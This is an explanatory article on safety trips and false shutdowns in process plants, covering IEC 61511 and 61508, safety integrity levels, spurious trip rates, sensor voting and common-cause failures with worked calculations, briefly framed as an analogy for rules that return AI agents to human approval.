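# Safety trips and false shutdowns in process plants, and what they teach about automatically withdrawing autonomy from AI agents

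## What is a safety trip, and how reliable must it be?

A safety trip is an automatic action that takes an industrial process to a safe state when a measurement passes a set limit. Chemical plants, refineries and offshore platforms use trips to respond to rising pressure, temperature or liquid level before a vessel bursts or a tank overflows. A trip may close a valve, stop a pump or cut off the fuel to a furnace. The equipment that carries out a plant's trips is its safety instrumented system (SIS), which engineers keep separate from the instruments that control the process from minute to minute.

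A trip can fail to act when the process needs it, and people may die in the fire or explosion that follows. It can also act when nothing is wrong, and the plant then loses production while it shuts down and restarts. Most measures that make one of these errors rarer make the other more common. Process engineers have worked on this trade-off for decades, and a similar one arises in controlling AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Like a trip, a rule that returns an agent to human approval after a run of errors or blocked actions can act without good reason or fail to act when it is needed.

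### A high-pressure trip from end to end

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a common kind of high-pressure trip. Piping rated for 139 bar feeds into piping rated for only 48 bar through a pressure control valve. If the control valve sticks open, the higher pressure reaches the weaker piping. Three transmitters measure the pressure there, one logic solver receives their signals, and two shutdown valves are installed in series in the line.

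Each transmitter turns the pressure into an electrical signal. The logic solver, a computer reserved for safety duty, compares the signals with the trip point of 48 bar. Once two of the three signals have reached that value, it commands the shutdown valves to close, and either valve alone is enough to stop the flow. The weak section is then cut off from the source of pressure, which is its safe state. (How many transmitters have to agree, and how many valves have to close, affects both kinds of error.)

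Engineers call the whole chain a safety instrumented function (SIF). IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the first part of the international standard IEC 61511, covers every device in the chain, from the sensors to the final elements, here the shutdown valves. The chain works only if each stage works, so a faultless computer is no use if the valves have seized open. A demand is a real process condition that requires a trip, here a pressure of 48 bar.

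A trip must be fast as well as reliable. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, gives the IEC's definition of process safety time as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that would follow if the trip did not act. The sensor delay, computation time and valve travel time must together fit within that period, because a trip that acts too late is effectively a missed trip.

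Most trips work by cutting power. Usually, a small electrical valve (a solenoid valve) keeps compressed air on the shutdown valve's actuator as long as the logic solver supplies current. To trip, the logic solver cuts the current, the air escapes and a spring closes the shutdown valve. A broken wire, a blown fuse or a failed air supply has the same effect. Engineers call this arrangement "de-energise to trip". It immediately reveals many faults that would otherwise stay hidden until the trip was needed, but each of them causes a false trip.

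Some functions, such as starting a fire-water pump, cannot work that way because they need power to reach the safe state. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 unchanged, and its clause 11.2.11 sets extra requirements for subsystems that do not go to the safe state on loss of power. The designer has to provide detection of a broken circuit, a back-up supply such as batteries, and detection of lost power. A de-energise-to-trip circuit in effect gives warning of a broken circuit or lost power without this added equipment.

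Clause 11.2.7 of the same edition requires the SIS to hold the process in the safe state after a trip until someone resets it, even if the pressure has fallen, unless the plant's own safety requirements specify otherwise. A false trip therefore interrupts the process for at least as long as it takes a person to establish that the trip was false.

### The other layers of protection

A trip is one of several protections, and ideally it seldom has to act. According to Gould, the basic process control system should act first, then alarms that call for an operator to intervene, then trips, then relief valves. Each should act only if the one before it has failed to keep the process within its limits.

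In Ye's pipeline, the control system continuously adjusts the pressure control valve to hold the pressure steady. If the pressure still drifts up, an alarm can prompt an operator to find out why and close something by hand. If that fails, or if the pressure climbs faster than anyone can respond, the trip acts. The last of these layers is a relief valve, a spring-loaded valve that the pressure itself pushes open, so it needs no electricity or computer. It discharges the excess to a flare or another safe place. The 2003 edition of the standard adds outer layers, including evacuation procedures and the surrounding community's emergency response, which limit the harm after the process has escaped control.

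IEC's introduction to the 2016 edition says that an inherently safe process design is best in most situations, with protective systems, such as trips, to deal with the remaining risk. For example, piping that could withstand 139 bar throughout would not need Ye's trip. Designers use trips where the stronger or simpler design is impractical.

An emergency shutdown works like Ye's trip but isolates a whole unit or platform instead of one line. It closes the valves at the boundary, stops the machinery and often vents the contents to the flare. A gas detector, a fire detector or a person can start it. Clause 11.2.8 of the 2003 edition requires a manual way to operate the final elements, such as a push button, that does not depend on the logic solver, again unless the plant's safety requirements direct otherwise. An operator can then still close the valves if the logic solver has failed.

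Trips are kept separate from normal control so that a single fault does not both create the demand for a trip and disable the trip. If one transmitter served both and stuck at a reading of 40 bar, the controller would respond to the false low reading by opening the control valve further, and the real pressure would climb. The logic solver would still receive 40 bar and would not trip.

Practitioners and the standard differ on how strict the separation has to be. Gould says the SIS must share no sensors, logic or final elements with the control system. Clause 11.2.10 of the 2003 edition lets a plant use one device for both purposes, even where its failure would cause a demand on the trip, provided that an analysis confirms the overall risk is acceptable. According to a note to the clause, the analysis is needed because the shared device's failure would create an immediate demand that the SIS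 may be unable to respond to.

### Missed trips, false trips and false shutdowns

IEC 61511 defines a dangerous failure as one that "impedes or disables a given safety action". The standard example is a shutdown valve that has seized open. IEC 61508, the parent standard of IEC 61511, defines a safe failure as one that triggers the safety function when it isn't needed, or makes this more likely. A transmitter that fails to a high reading is safe in this sense because it pushes the process towards shutdown.

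"Safe" and "dangerous" describe a failure's effect on one particular function, so they can mislead if read more broadly. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that an unneeded activation can itself create a hazard. For example, an airbag may inflate during normal driving, or a valve may close without cause at the outlet of a production separator, the vessel in which an oil platform separates its well fluids. OREDA, the offshore industry's collection of reliability data, classes spurious activations as critical failures because they interrupt production, so the same event can be recorded as "critical" there and "safe" elsewhere.

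Operators notice a false trip within seconds, but the failure behind a missed trip usually gives no sign. A valve that has seized open looks the same as one that is open because the plant is running normally. Plants therefore have to test for such failures, or they will discover them only when a trip is needed.

"False trip" is also looser than it sounds. Plant records may use it for a faulty transmitter, for the closure of a valve or for the loss of an entire unit. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, separated these, and their definitions turn on how far the unneeded action spreads:

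- A spurious operation is the activation of one element of the SIS without a specified process demand.
- A spurious trip is the activation of one or more elements such that the SIS performs a safety instrumented function without such a demand.
- A spurious shutdown is a partial or full shutdown of the process without such a demand.

In Ye's pipeline, if one of the three transmitters fails to a high reading, that is only a spurious operation, because the logic solver needs two high readings to close the valves. If a second transmitter fails high before a technician has repaired the first, the logic solver closes the valves, which is a spurious trip. A spurious trip also occurs if a leaking air line causes one of the shutdown valves to close, because that valve alone can stop the flow. A trip becomes a shutdown when it halts all or part of the process, as it would here. A function that only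 starts a fire-water pump can trip falsely while the process keeps running. A process can also shut down without any trip, for example because a control valve has jammed shut.

Hardware faults cause only some false trips. Lundteigen and Rausand also count false demands, which are of two kinds. In the first, the system responds to something harmless that resembles the hazard, as when a flame detector reacts to reflected sunlight. In the second, it responds to a real condition that it wasn't designed to catch, such as a welder's flame. The detector has worked correctly in the second case, so making it more reliable would not have prevented the trip. Human error and the loss of shared utilities such as power or air make up much of the rest of their list.

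The spurious trip rate (STR) is the expected number of false trips per unit of time. Lundteigen and Rausand treat false trips as a Poisson process, in which trips arrive independently at a constant average rate. Rates that look negligible for one function add up across a plant. If each of 100 functions has an average of one false trip in 50 years, together they average two a year, and the chance of a year without any is e⁻², or about 14%.

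### What the two standards govern

Both standards come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes technical standards by consensus among national committees. The general standard, IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), applies wherever such systems carry out safety functions, in any industry. One of its main purposes is to help committees write standards for particular sectors. IEC 61511 is the standard for the process sector, which includes chemicals, oil and gas, pulp and paper, pharmaceuticals, food and drink, and non-nuclear power generation.

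Companies that make devices generally follow IEC 61508, and those that use them follow IEC 61511. A company that develops a new pressure transmitter, or writes the software embedded in a logic solver, follows IEC 61508. The firm that selects the transmitter for Ye's pipeline, sets the trip point at 48 bar and programs the logic follows IEC 61511, as does the plant that maintains it all afterwards. However, anyone who writes the application program in a full-variability language, meaning a general-purpose programming language, follows IEC 61508 instead. IEC 61511 otherwise covers programs written in the restricted languages common in industrial control, where a programmer connects ready-made logic blocks, which leaves less room for unforeseen behaviour.

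IEC 61511 covers a trip from the hazard study that first suggests it to its removal from the plant. The standard does not assign responsibility for each task or specify how reliable a trip for a given hazard must be. The required reliability depends on the plant and on how much risk its owner and the national authorities accept. National regulations take precedence where they exist.

The second edition of IEC 61511-1, published in February 2016, is in force, with a corrigendum of September 2016 and an amendment of August 2017. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), sold as "IEC 61511:2026" with a publication date of 13 February 2026, is a bundle of the existing parts, which date from 2016 to 2020, though a buyer could easily mistake it for a new edition.

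The parent standard, IEC 61508, is closer to a change. The 2010 edition still applies, but voting on the third edition of part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, when the text was still listed as in development. The 61508 Association expects the edition to be available in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new part 1 adds more detailed requirements on the competence of people and clarifies the standard's scope with respect to artificial intelligence, which it treats as a class of software technology. Its requirements on artificial intelligence cover only the analysis of hazards and risks, and it refers to outside guidance for the rest. IEC's part 2 under the same title (2026) introduces requirements on common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several devices. The immediate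 effect on process plants is likely to be small, because IEC 61511-1 cites the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 by date, and under its own rules a dated reference means that edition only.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61511 expresses the required reliability of a trip as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a trip that rarely faces demands, by convention no more than once a year, each level covers a range of average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), the chance that the trip fails to act when a demand comes. The 2003 edition sets the ranges as follows.

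| SIL | PFDavg | Risk reduction factor (1/PFDavg) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

A SIL 1 trip may miss as many as one demand in ten, and a SIL 3 trip fewer than one in a thousand. Each step up the scale reduces the permitted share of misses by a factor of ten. IEC 61511 does not apply to functions below SIL 1. At the other end, the 2003 edition calls SIL 4 functions rare in the process industry and tells designers to avoid them where practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and harder to maintain for decades. It suggests a safer process design or an additional layer of protection instead. (Functions in constant or frequent use have a separate scale, based on dangerous failures per hour.)

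The usual formula for the PFDavg of a single channel, meaning one set of devices with no duplicates, has a short derivation. Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T the interval between proof tests, the periodic tests that reveal those failures. The derivation assumes that the test finds every hidden failure, repair takes almost no time, and λ is constant.

Just after a test the channel certainly works. The probability that it has failed by a time t later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is much smaller than 1. The probability of finding it dead thus starts at zero, climbs in almost a straight line and reaches about λT just before the next test. A demand may come at any moment in the interval with equal likelihood, so the figure that matters is the average height of that line:

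PFDavg = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT) ≈ λT/2

A failure that occurs at a random moment stays hidden, on average, for half the interval between tests. Ye's general formula for unrevealed failures gives the same λT/2 for a single channel.

A simpler version of the high-pressure trip has one transmitter, one logic solver and one valve, with assumed hidden dangerous failure rates of 0.002, 0.0005 and 0.0075 a year. A failure in any one disables the function, so the rates add up to λ = 0.01 a year, or an average of one hidden failure a century. With a yearly proof test, PFDavg is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, which lies in SIL 2. (The exact integral gives 0.00498.) Testing every three years instead would raise PFDavg to 0.015 and drop the trip to SIL 1, even with the same devices. Testing the valve every six months and the other devices yearly would lower PFDavg to about 0.003, because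 the valve accounts for most of the total failure rate.

The formula applies only to failures that stay hidden. Some devices run self-diagnostics that report certain dangerous faults as they occur, so the channel is out of action only until someone repairs it, which according to Ye often takes less than 100 hours. At the same rate of 0.01 failures a year, a downtime of 100 hours adds only about 0.0001 to the probability of a missed demand, about one-fortieth of what hidden failures add with yearly testing. Designers therefore highly value making failures visible.

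A calculated PFDavg deserves some caution because it covers only random hardware failures, at an assumed constant rate. A wrongly specified trip point or an error in the application program does not follow such a rate, and a proof test will not find it if the test is based on the same mistake. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 states that many systematic causes of failure can only be assessed qualitatively, which is one reason the standard devotes so much of its length to management, competence and verification.

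### How reliable a trip does a given hazard need?

To set a trip's safety integrity level (SIL), engineers estimate how often the harmful event would occur without the trip and compare that with the frequency they will tolerate. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the third part of IEC 61511, gives guidance on this step. A common method, layer-of-protection analysis, multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails.

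Suppose that the pipeline's pressure control fails once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, in a way that would overpressure the weak section. That is close to the lowest rate the 2003 edition allows anyone to assume, because it forbids claiming fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.09 a year, for an ordinary control system that places demands on a protection layer. Suppose also that the relief valve fails to open on one demand in 100, and that the company tolerates a rupture frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or once in 200,000 years.

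With the relief valve alone, ruptures would occur at 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. The trip has to reduce this to 0.000005, so

required PFDavg = 0.000005 / 0.001 = 0.005

This is a risk reduction factor of 200, so the trip needs SIL 2. The simplified trip above, with yearly testing, would just meet the requirement.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. Without credit for the relief valve, the trip would need a PFDavg of 0.00005 and would fall in SIL 4, which the standard advises against. The SIL band is also less precise than the PFDavg. A specification that recorded only "SIL 2" would permit a trip with a PFDavg of 0.009, which would allow ruptures at 9 × 10⁻⁶ a year, almost twice the tolerable frequency.

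A more troublesome assumption is that the layers fail independently, because their probabilities can be multiplied only if they do. The 2003 edition tells assessors to look for common causes of failure between layers. For example, the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the SIS sensors. In the calculation above, the chance that the trip and the relief valve both fail on the same demand is 0.005 × 0.01, or one in 20,000. If deposits blocked both on one demand in 1,000, that alone would cause 0.0001 ruptures a year, twenty times the tolerable frequency, and a better transmitter or logic solver would not prevent them.

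The plant also cannot count the control system as an additional layer in this case, because the control system's failure starts the event. Even when something else starts the event, the 2003 edition limits the credit for an ordinary control system to a risk reduction factor below 10.

### The error that SIL leaves out

Every number in the previous two sections concerns missed trips. Neither SIL nor PFDavg measures how often a trip acts without cause, so a trip that needlessly shut the plant down every week could still qualify for SIL 3.

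Two trips with the same PFDavg can differ widely in how often they shut a plant down falsely. Suppose two SIL 2 trips each have a PFDavg of 0.005 and a demand rate of 0.1 a year. Over 20 years, each will on average face two demands and miss 0.01 demands, so in all likelihood the plant's staff will never see either trip fail to act. If one trip has a transmitter that fails high once in 50 years and the other has a transmitter that fails high once in two years, the staff can expect 0.4 false trips from the first and ten from the second over the same period. More frequent proof tests would reduce PFDavg for both trips but would not reduce the number of false trips.

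IEC 61511 addresses false trips briefly. Clause 10.3.2 of part 1 requires the safety requirements specification, which sets out what each trip has to do, to include the "maximum allowable spurious trip rate for each SIF", as Ye quotes it. The 2003 edition had the same item in clause 10.3.1. So a designer has to state a limit on false trips as well as a SIL. But unlike PFDavg, the spurious trip rate has no table of bands, and Ye notes that neither IEC 61511 nor IEC 61508 gives a formula for calculating it. In Ye's experience as a safety consultant, engineers often ignore the requirement because they associate spurious trips only with "safe" failures. He offers no survey to support this, but a requirement without a scale or method is easy to neglect. One of his reasons for taking it seriously is that operators who lose trust in a trip may bypass it.

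Formulas for the rate of false trips exist outside the standards, but they disagree even for a single channel. Lundteigen and Rausand compare three. The PDS method, a Norwegian approach to reliability prediction, counts only failures that activate a device without need. Rausand's textbook and a technical report of the International Society of Automation also count dangerous failures that diagnostics detect. Ye attributes the difference to how the plant has configured the trip. Some systems shut the process down as soon as they detect a dangerous fault in themselves, so each such fault causes a trip without a demand. Others raise an alarm and keep the process running during the repair.

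Where a function operates on demand and has no spare channel, clause 11.3.2 of the 2003 edition lets a plant either keep running while it repairs a detected fault or take the process to a safe state. If it keeps running, it must finish the repair within the time assumed in its reliability calculation and, until then, use other measures that reduce the risk at least as much as the healthy trip did. If it cannot do both, it must take the process to a safe state. Two plants with identical hardware and SILs can therefore report different spurious trip rates, because one stops for every fault it detects and the other stops only when it cannot repair the fault in time.

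## How does voting between sensors trade missed trips against false ones?

When a trip relies on one transmitter, a fault in it can cause either a false trip or a missed one. Plants can instead install several transmitters and have the logic solver count how many have reached the trip point. In MooN voting (read "M out of N"), the trip acts when at least M of the N channels signal for it. Engineers call each signal a vote. M and N determine which error becomes rarer and by how much.

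### Four arrangements of switches

*Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a guide from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, explains voting with simple switches. Current flows through a closed switch while the process is normal. The switch opens when the measurement passes its limit, and the plant shuts down when the current stops. A switch fails dangerously if its contacts weld shut, because it can then never stop the current. If the switch or its wiring breaks, the current stops even though the process is normal.

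With one switch (1oo1), a single weld disables the trip and a single break shuts the plant down. Kenexis describes this arrangement as the most common, the cheapest and the easiest to maintain, and advises using it wherever it meets the targets for both safety and false trips.

In 1oo2 voting, two switches sit in series, one after the other on the same wire. Either can stop the current alone, so the trip fails only if both weld shut. But a break in either one shuts the plant down, so having two switches makes a false shutdown more likely.

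In 2oo2 voting, the switches are wired in parallel. A break in one branch doesn't cause a false trip, because current still flows through the other. But a weld in either branch disables the trip, because it keeps the current flowing even when the other switch opens. Kenexis therefore restricts 2oo2 to functions with low requirements, such as SIL 1.

In the 2oo3 circuit, each of three switches, A, B and C, has two contacts. The six contacts form three parallel pairs, wired in series: A with B, B with C, and A with C. The current stops when any two switches open, because both contacts in one of the pairs are then open. The circuit therefore still works with one weld, which could otherwise prevent a trip, or one break, which could otherwise cause a false one. According to Kenexis, 2oo3 is the most complex and costly of the four arrangements, but it is popular where a function needs SIL 2 or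 SIL 3 and the plant cannot tolerate the false trips of 1oo2.

### The mirror image of a voting group

A 2oo2 group trips falsely only if both channels vote falsely, just as a 1oo2 group misses a trip only if both channels fail to vote for it. Ye states the general rule that a group that is MooN for tripping is (N−M+1)ooN for avoiding false trips. A false trip takes M false votes, so to avoid one, at most M−1 channels can vote falsely and at least N−M+1 must not. In Ye's example of 2oo5 voting, any two false readings cause a trip, so at least four of the five sensors must give no false reading.

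An MooN group still trips on demand with up to N−M channels stuck, and it avoids a false trip with up to M−1 channels voting falsely. These two tolerances always add up to N−1. A pair of sensors can therefore tolerate either one stuck sensor or one false reading, and the designer must choose which. With three sensors the total is two, and 2oo3 tolerates one failure of each kind. With four sensors, 2oo4 tolerates two stuck sensors and one false reading, while 3oo4 tolerates one stuck sensor and two false readings.

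The same trade-off applies to shutdown valves. The second valve in Ye's pipeline is a spare for stopping the flow on demand, but it is also one more device that can interrupt the flow if it fails.

### Formulas for a group of sensors

The formulas are easiest to follow when sensors fail independently. A 1oo2 group misses a demand only if both sensors have failed. At time t after a proof test, each has failed with probability of about λt, so both have failed with probability of about (λt)². The average of (λt)² over a test interval T is λ²T²/3. Squaring the single-channel average of λT/2 would give λ²T²/4, which is too low because both sensors' failure probabilities are highest at the same time, towards the end of the interval.

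Lundteigen and Rausand derive the false trip rate in a similar way. In a 2oo3 group, any of the three sensors may produce the first false reading, so it arrives at a rate of 3λ. The group trips only if one of the other two also fails before a technician has repaired the first, which has a probability of about 2λ times the repair time. The false trip rate is therefore 6λ² times the repair time.

Sensors do not fail fully independently, because a single cause such as a wrong calibration can disable several at once. The usual correction is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause shared with the others. It splits each failure rate into an independent part, (1−β)λ, and a common-cause part, βλ, which in the simplest model disables every channel together. With this correction, Ye's general formulas are:

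PFD = N! / [(M−1)! (N−M+2)!] × [(1−β) λ_DU T]^(N−M+1) + β λ_DU T/2

STR = N! / [(M−1)! (N−M)!] × [(1−β) λ_STR]^M × MDT^(M−1) + β λ_STR

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of channels, all identical, and M is the number of votes needed for a trip.
- PFD is the average probability that the group misses a demand because of hidden failures.
- STR is the group's spurious trip rate, in false trips per hour.
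- λ_DU is one channel's rate of dangerous undetected failures, the hidden ones, per hour.
- λ_STR is one channel's rate of failures that produce a false vote, per hour.
- T is the interval between proof tests, in hours.
- MDT is the mean down time, in hours, from a false vote until the channel is back in service.
- β is the beta factor, which may have a different value in each formula.
- The exclamation mark denotes a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.

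β is set to zero throughout the formula when a single sensor failure is enough to cause a missed trip (the PFD of 1oo1 and 2oo2) or a false trip (the STR of 1oo1 and 1oo2).

Both formulas are approximations that hold while λ_DU T and λ_STR MDT are much smaller than 1. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) sets out the longer formulas from part 6 of IEC 61508, which also include detected faults and repair times. Without those, the independent terms reduce to Ye's results, λ²T²/3 for 1oo2 and λ²T² for 2oo3.

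### A worked example

Suppose each sensor has 2 hidden dangerous failures and 4 false readings per million hours. The plant tests the sensors once a year (every 8,760 hours), repairs take 24 hours, and β is 5% for both kinds of failure. These rates are realistic for level transmitters. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives 1.9 and 4.2 per million hours. The 1.9 figure is based on 57 hidden failures among 542 transmitters at nine facilities, and it ranges from 0.7 to 4.1 depending on the measuring principle.

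For a 2oo3 group, λ_DU T is 0.01752, and 95% of that is 0.01664. The first term of the PFD formula is 0.01664², or 0.000277. The common-cause term is 0.05 × 0.01752/2, or 0.000438. Adding the two terms gives a PFD of about 0.00072.

For false trips, the independent term is 6 × (0.95 × 4 × 10⁻⁶)² × 24, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The common-cause term is 0.05 × 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly a hundred times larger. Their sum, multiplied by 8,760 hours, comes to 0.0018 false trips a year. The same steps for the other arrangements give:

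| Voting | PFD | False trips per year, one group | False trips per year, 200 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.0088 | 0.035 | 7 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00053 | 0.070 | 14 |
| 2oo2 | 0.0175 | 0.0018 | 0.35 |
| 2oo3 | 0.00072 | 0.0018 | 0.35 |

Compared with a single sensor, 1oo2 voting makes missed trips about 16 times rarer but doubles false trips, while 2oo2 voting makes false trips 20 times rarer but doubles missed ones. A plant with two sensors therefore has to choose which kind of error to reduce. Three sensors can reduce both, making missed trips 12 times rarer and false trips 20 times rarer than with one sensor. However, the third sensor has to be bought, wired, tested and maintained, and the PFD is about a third higher than with 1oo2.

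At 0.070 false trips a year, a single group has only one false trip in 14 years, but 200 groups together have more than one a month. At 0.0018 a year, 200 groups have one in almost three years.

### How often sensors fail together

Common causes account for 83% of the PFD of the 1oo2 group and 61% of that of the 2oo3 group. They also account for about 99% or more of false trips in the 2oo2 and 2oo3 groups. Two independent false readings within the same 24 hours would trip a given 2oo3 group only about once in 55,000 years.

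More sensors of the same kind therefore add little. A fourth sensor, in 2oo4 voting, lowers the PFD from 0.00072 to 0.00044 and leaves the false trip rate at 0.0018 a year. Further sensors barely lower the PFD, because adding more cannot bring it below the common-cause term of 0.000438. Halving β for the original three sensors would lower the PFD to 0.00051 and halve the false trips.

Calculations that leave out common causes greatly overstate the benefit of redundancy. Kenexis compares the four arrangements using a single sensor with 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ false trips per hour, and gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for 2oo2, which is about 1,500 times lower. That figure matches the formula with β at zero and a repair time of 72 hours. With β at 5%, the common-cause term alone would be 2.25 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the 2oo2 rate would be only about 20 times lower than the single sensor's.

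So the value of β matters more than almost any other input, but for a long time there was little evidence for it. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, note that the values used in the oil and gas industry were based mostly on expert judgement and figures from nuclear plants. To get better values, they reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian installations with staff from each site. They classified each failure and looked for groups of similar components that had failed from the same cause at about the same time.

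In every equipment group for which they proposed a value, the fraction was higher than designers had assumed:

| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | β in the 2013 handbook | β proposed in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
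| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |

The proposed values involve a good deal of judgement. For level transmitters, for example, 13 of the 54 hidden failures belonged to three common-cause events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%, while counting each event as a pair of failures gives 13%. A third method, which adjusts for the number of components exposed to each event, gives 18% if one assumes that the transmitters stood in groups of nine. Hauge and colleagues settled on 15%. They counted components that failed together even when they belonged to different safety functions, and they acknowledge that this can make the estimate too high for a single voting group. β also varied greatly between installations. For shutdown valves, it ranged from 5% at one site to 40% at another.

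The 2021 handbook cites this study as the basis for its updated factors and gives a β of 10% for level transmitters, which is lower than the 2015 proposal but well above the 6% in the 2013 edition. In the worked example, a β of 10% would raise the PFD of the 2oo3 group from 0.00072 to 0.0011, and a β of 15% would raise it to 0.0015. Either value would move the sensor group, taken alone, from the SIL 3 range to SIL 2.

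Practitioners disagree about whether designers set β too high or too low. The 61508 Association says that designers typically use the most conservative values without a proper evaluation. Part 6 of IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 questions for setting β, and it never gives more than 10% for sensors and valves. Hauge and colleagues think this ceiling may be too low for some facilities. A designer could therefore use the highest value the checklist allows and still underestimate the failures that occur in service.

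The causes Hauge and colleagues found were mostly ordinary. Nine level transmitters gave wrong readings because someone had chosen a measuring principle that did not suit the vessel. Five pressure transmitters were calibrated incorrectly. Two flame detectors near each other had loose wires, probably left by maintenance work. A second sensor of the same type, in the same place and maintained by the same technician, offers little protection against such mistakes. Sensors that work on different principles can help, especially for liquid level, which is hard to measure in changing conditions. Hauge and colleagues expect less benefit for pressure transmitters and valves, and they warn that technicians become less familiar with each device as the variety grows.

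### Does a common cause disable every sensor?

The simple beta model assumes that either one channel fails alone or all of them fail together. Hauge and colleagues point out that real events often involve only some of the components failing, such as two or three out of four. The Norwegian PDS method accounts for this by multiplying β by a configuration factor, C_MooN. In PDS, β is the probability that a second, specified sensor fails from the same cause, given that the first has failed.

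For missed trips, Ottermo and colleagues give a factor of 1.0 for 1oo2, 0.5 for 1oo3 and 2.0 for 2oo3. The last value follows from the other two. A 2oo3 group fails if any two of its three sensors fail. Each of the three possible pairs fails with a probability proportional to β, which gives 3β. But this total counts an event that disables all three sensors, with a probability proportional to 0.5β, once for each pair. Subtracting the two extra counts leaves 3β − 2 × 0.5β = 2β.

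This changes two of the results above. First, adding another identical sensor helps more than in the simple model, because a common cause may not affect it. The factor falls from 1.0 for 1oo2 to 0.5 for 1oo3 and 0.3 for 1oo4, so the benefit shrinks with each sensor but does not stop abruptly. Second, 2oo2 and 2oo3 no longer have the same false trip rate; the table shows equal rates only because it uses the simple model. By the mirror-image rule, for false trips 2oo2 is treated as 1oo2, with a factor of 1.0, while 2oo3 remains 2oo3, with a factor of 2.0. In the worked example, the 2oo3 group would have about 0.0035 false trips a year instead of 0.0018. Across 200 groups, that is 0.7 a year.

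IEC 61508 has a milder correction of the same kind. The 61508 Association applies it to three pressure transmitters in 2oo3 voting. The standard's multiplier of 1.5 raises β from 10% to 15%, which increases the transmitters' combined PFD from 0.000236 to 0.000344. Common causes already made up over 90% of the lower figure.

The evidence on β is much weaker for false trips. Hauge and colleagues analysed only hidden dangerous failures, though they note that safe failures may have common causes too. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the IEC 61508 checklist may not suit false trips, because the shared causes may differ. For example, a stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing but cannot make it close early. Yet the calculated false trip rate of a 2oo3 group is almost exactly proportional to β. If β for false readings were 15% instead of 5%, the 200 groups in the example would together have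 about one false trip a year instead of one every three years.

### False trips that sensor voting does not prevent

The formulas so far cover false readings from sensor faults. For each part of the trip, Lundteigen and Rausand also add the contributions of false demands and of detected faults that the plant has set to cause a trip.

False demands cause false trips at a rate equal to their frequency multiplied by 1 − PFDavg, because the trip has to be working to respond. PFDavg is small, so nearly every false demand becomes a false trip. Voting may help when the misleading signal reaches only one detector, as reflected sunlight might, but it doesn't help when all the detectors can see a welder's flame.

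Detected faults can cause as many false trips as false readings do. The level transmitter in the 2021 handbook has 4.2 safe failures per million hours and another 4.4 dangerous failures that its diagnostics detect. If the plant trips on every detected fault in a single transmitter, the false trip rate rises from 4.2 to 8.6 per million hours, or from about 0.037 to 0.075 a year. Adding a second transmitter in 1oo2 voting would increase false trips by about the same amount.

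Losing a utility such as air or hydraulic pressure affects the valves directly, whatever the transmitters read. Ottermo and colleagues class loss of hydraulic supply as a safe failure in a de-energise-to-trip design and as a dangerous one where the valve needs that supply to move. Hauge and colleagues describe a dangerous failure during a fire, when several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly, probably because an overhaul of their shared hydraulic unit had left air in the lines. They recommend modelling such a unit as a separate item instead of including it in β.

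Valves can cause more false trips than sensors. The 61508 Association's example has three transmitters in 2oo3 voting and two valve assemblies in 1oo2, like Ye's pipeline. Each transmitter has 0.5 safe failures per million hours and each valve assembly has 3.9. If every safe failure of a valve closes it, Ye's formula gives about 0.0004 false trips a year from the transmitters and 0.068 from the valves. The valves would cause over 150 times as many false trips as the transmitters, so a better voting arrangement for the transmitters would not noticeably reduce the total. In the same example, the valves also contribute about four-fifths of the probability of a missed trip.

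### What happens when one sensor in a 2oo3 group fails

A 2oo3 group keeps working after one failure, but its voting rule changes depending on the type of failure. In the switch circuit, if switch A breaks open, B alone carries the current in its pair with A, and C alone in its own pair with A. Opening either B or C then stops the current, so the group has become 1oo2. If switch A welds shut, the two pairs that contain it can no longer stop the current. Only the pair of B and C can, and both must open, so the group has become 2oo2.

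| State of the third sensor | Remaining group | PFD in that state | False trips per year in that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2oo3 | 0.00072 | 0.0018 |
| Voting falsely to trip | 1oo2 | 0.00053 | 0.070 |
| Unable to vote | 2oo2 | 0.0175 | 0.0018 |

(The figures are for a group that stayed in each state permanently, with the failure rates of the worked example.)

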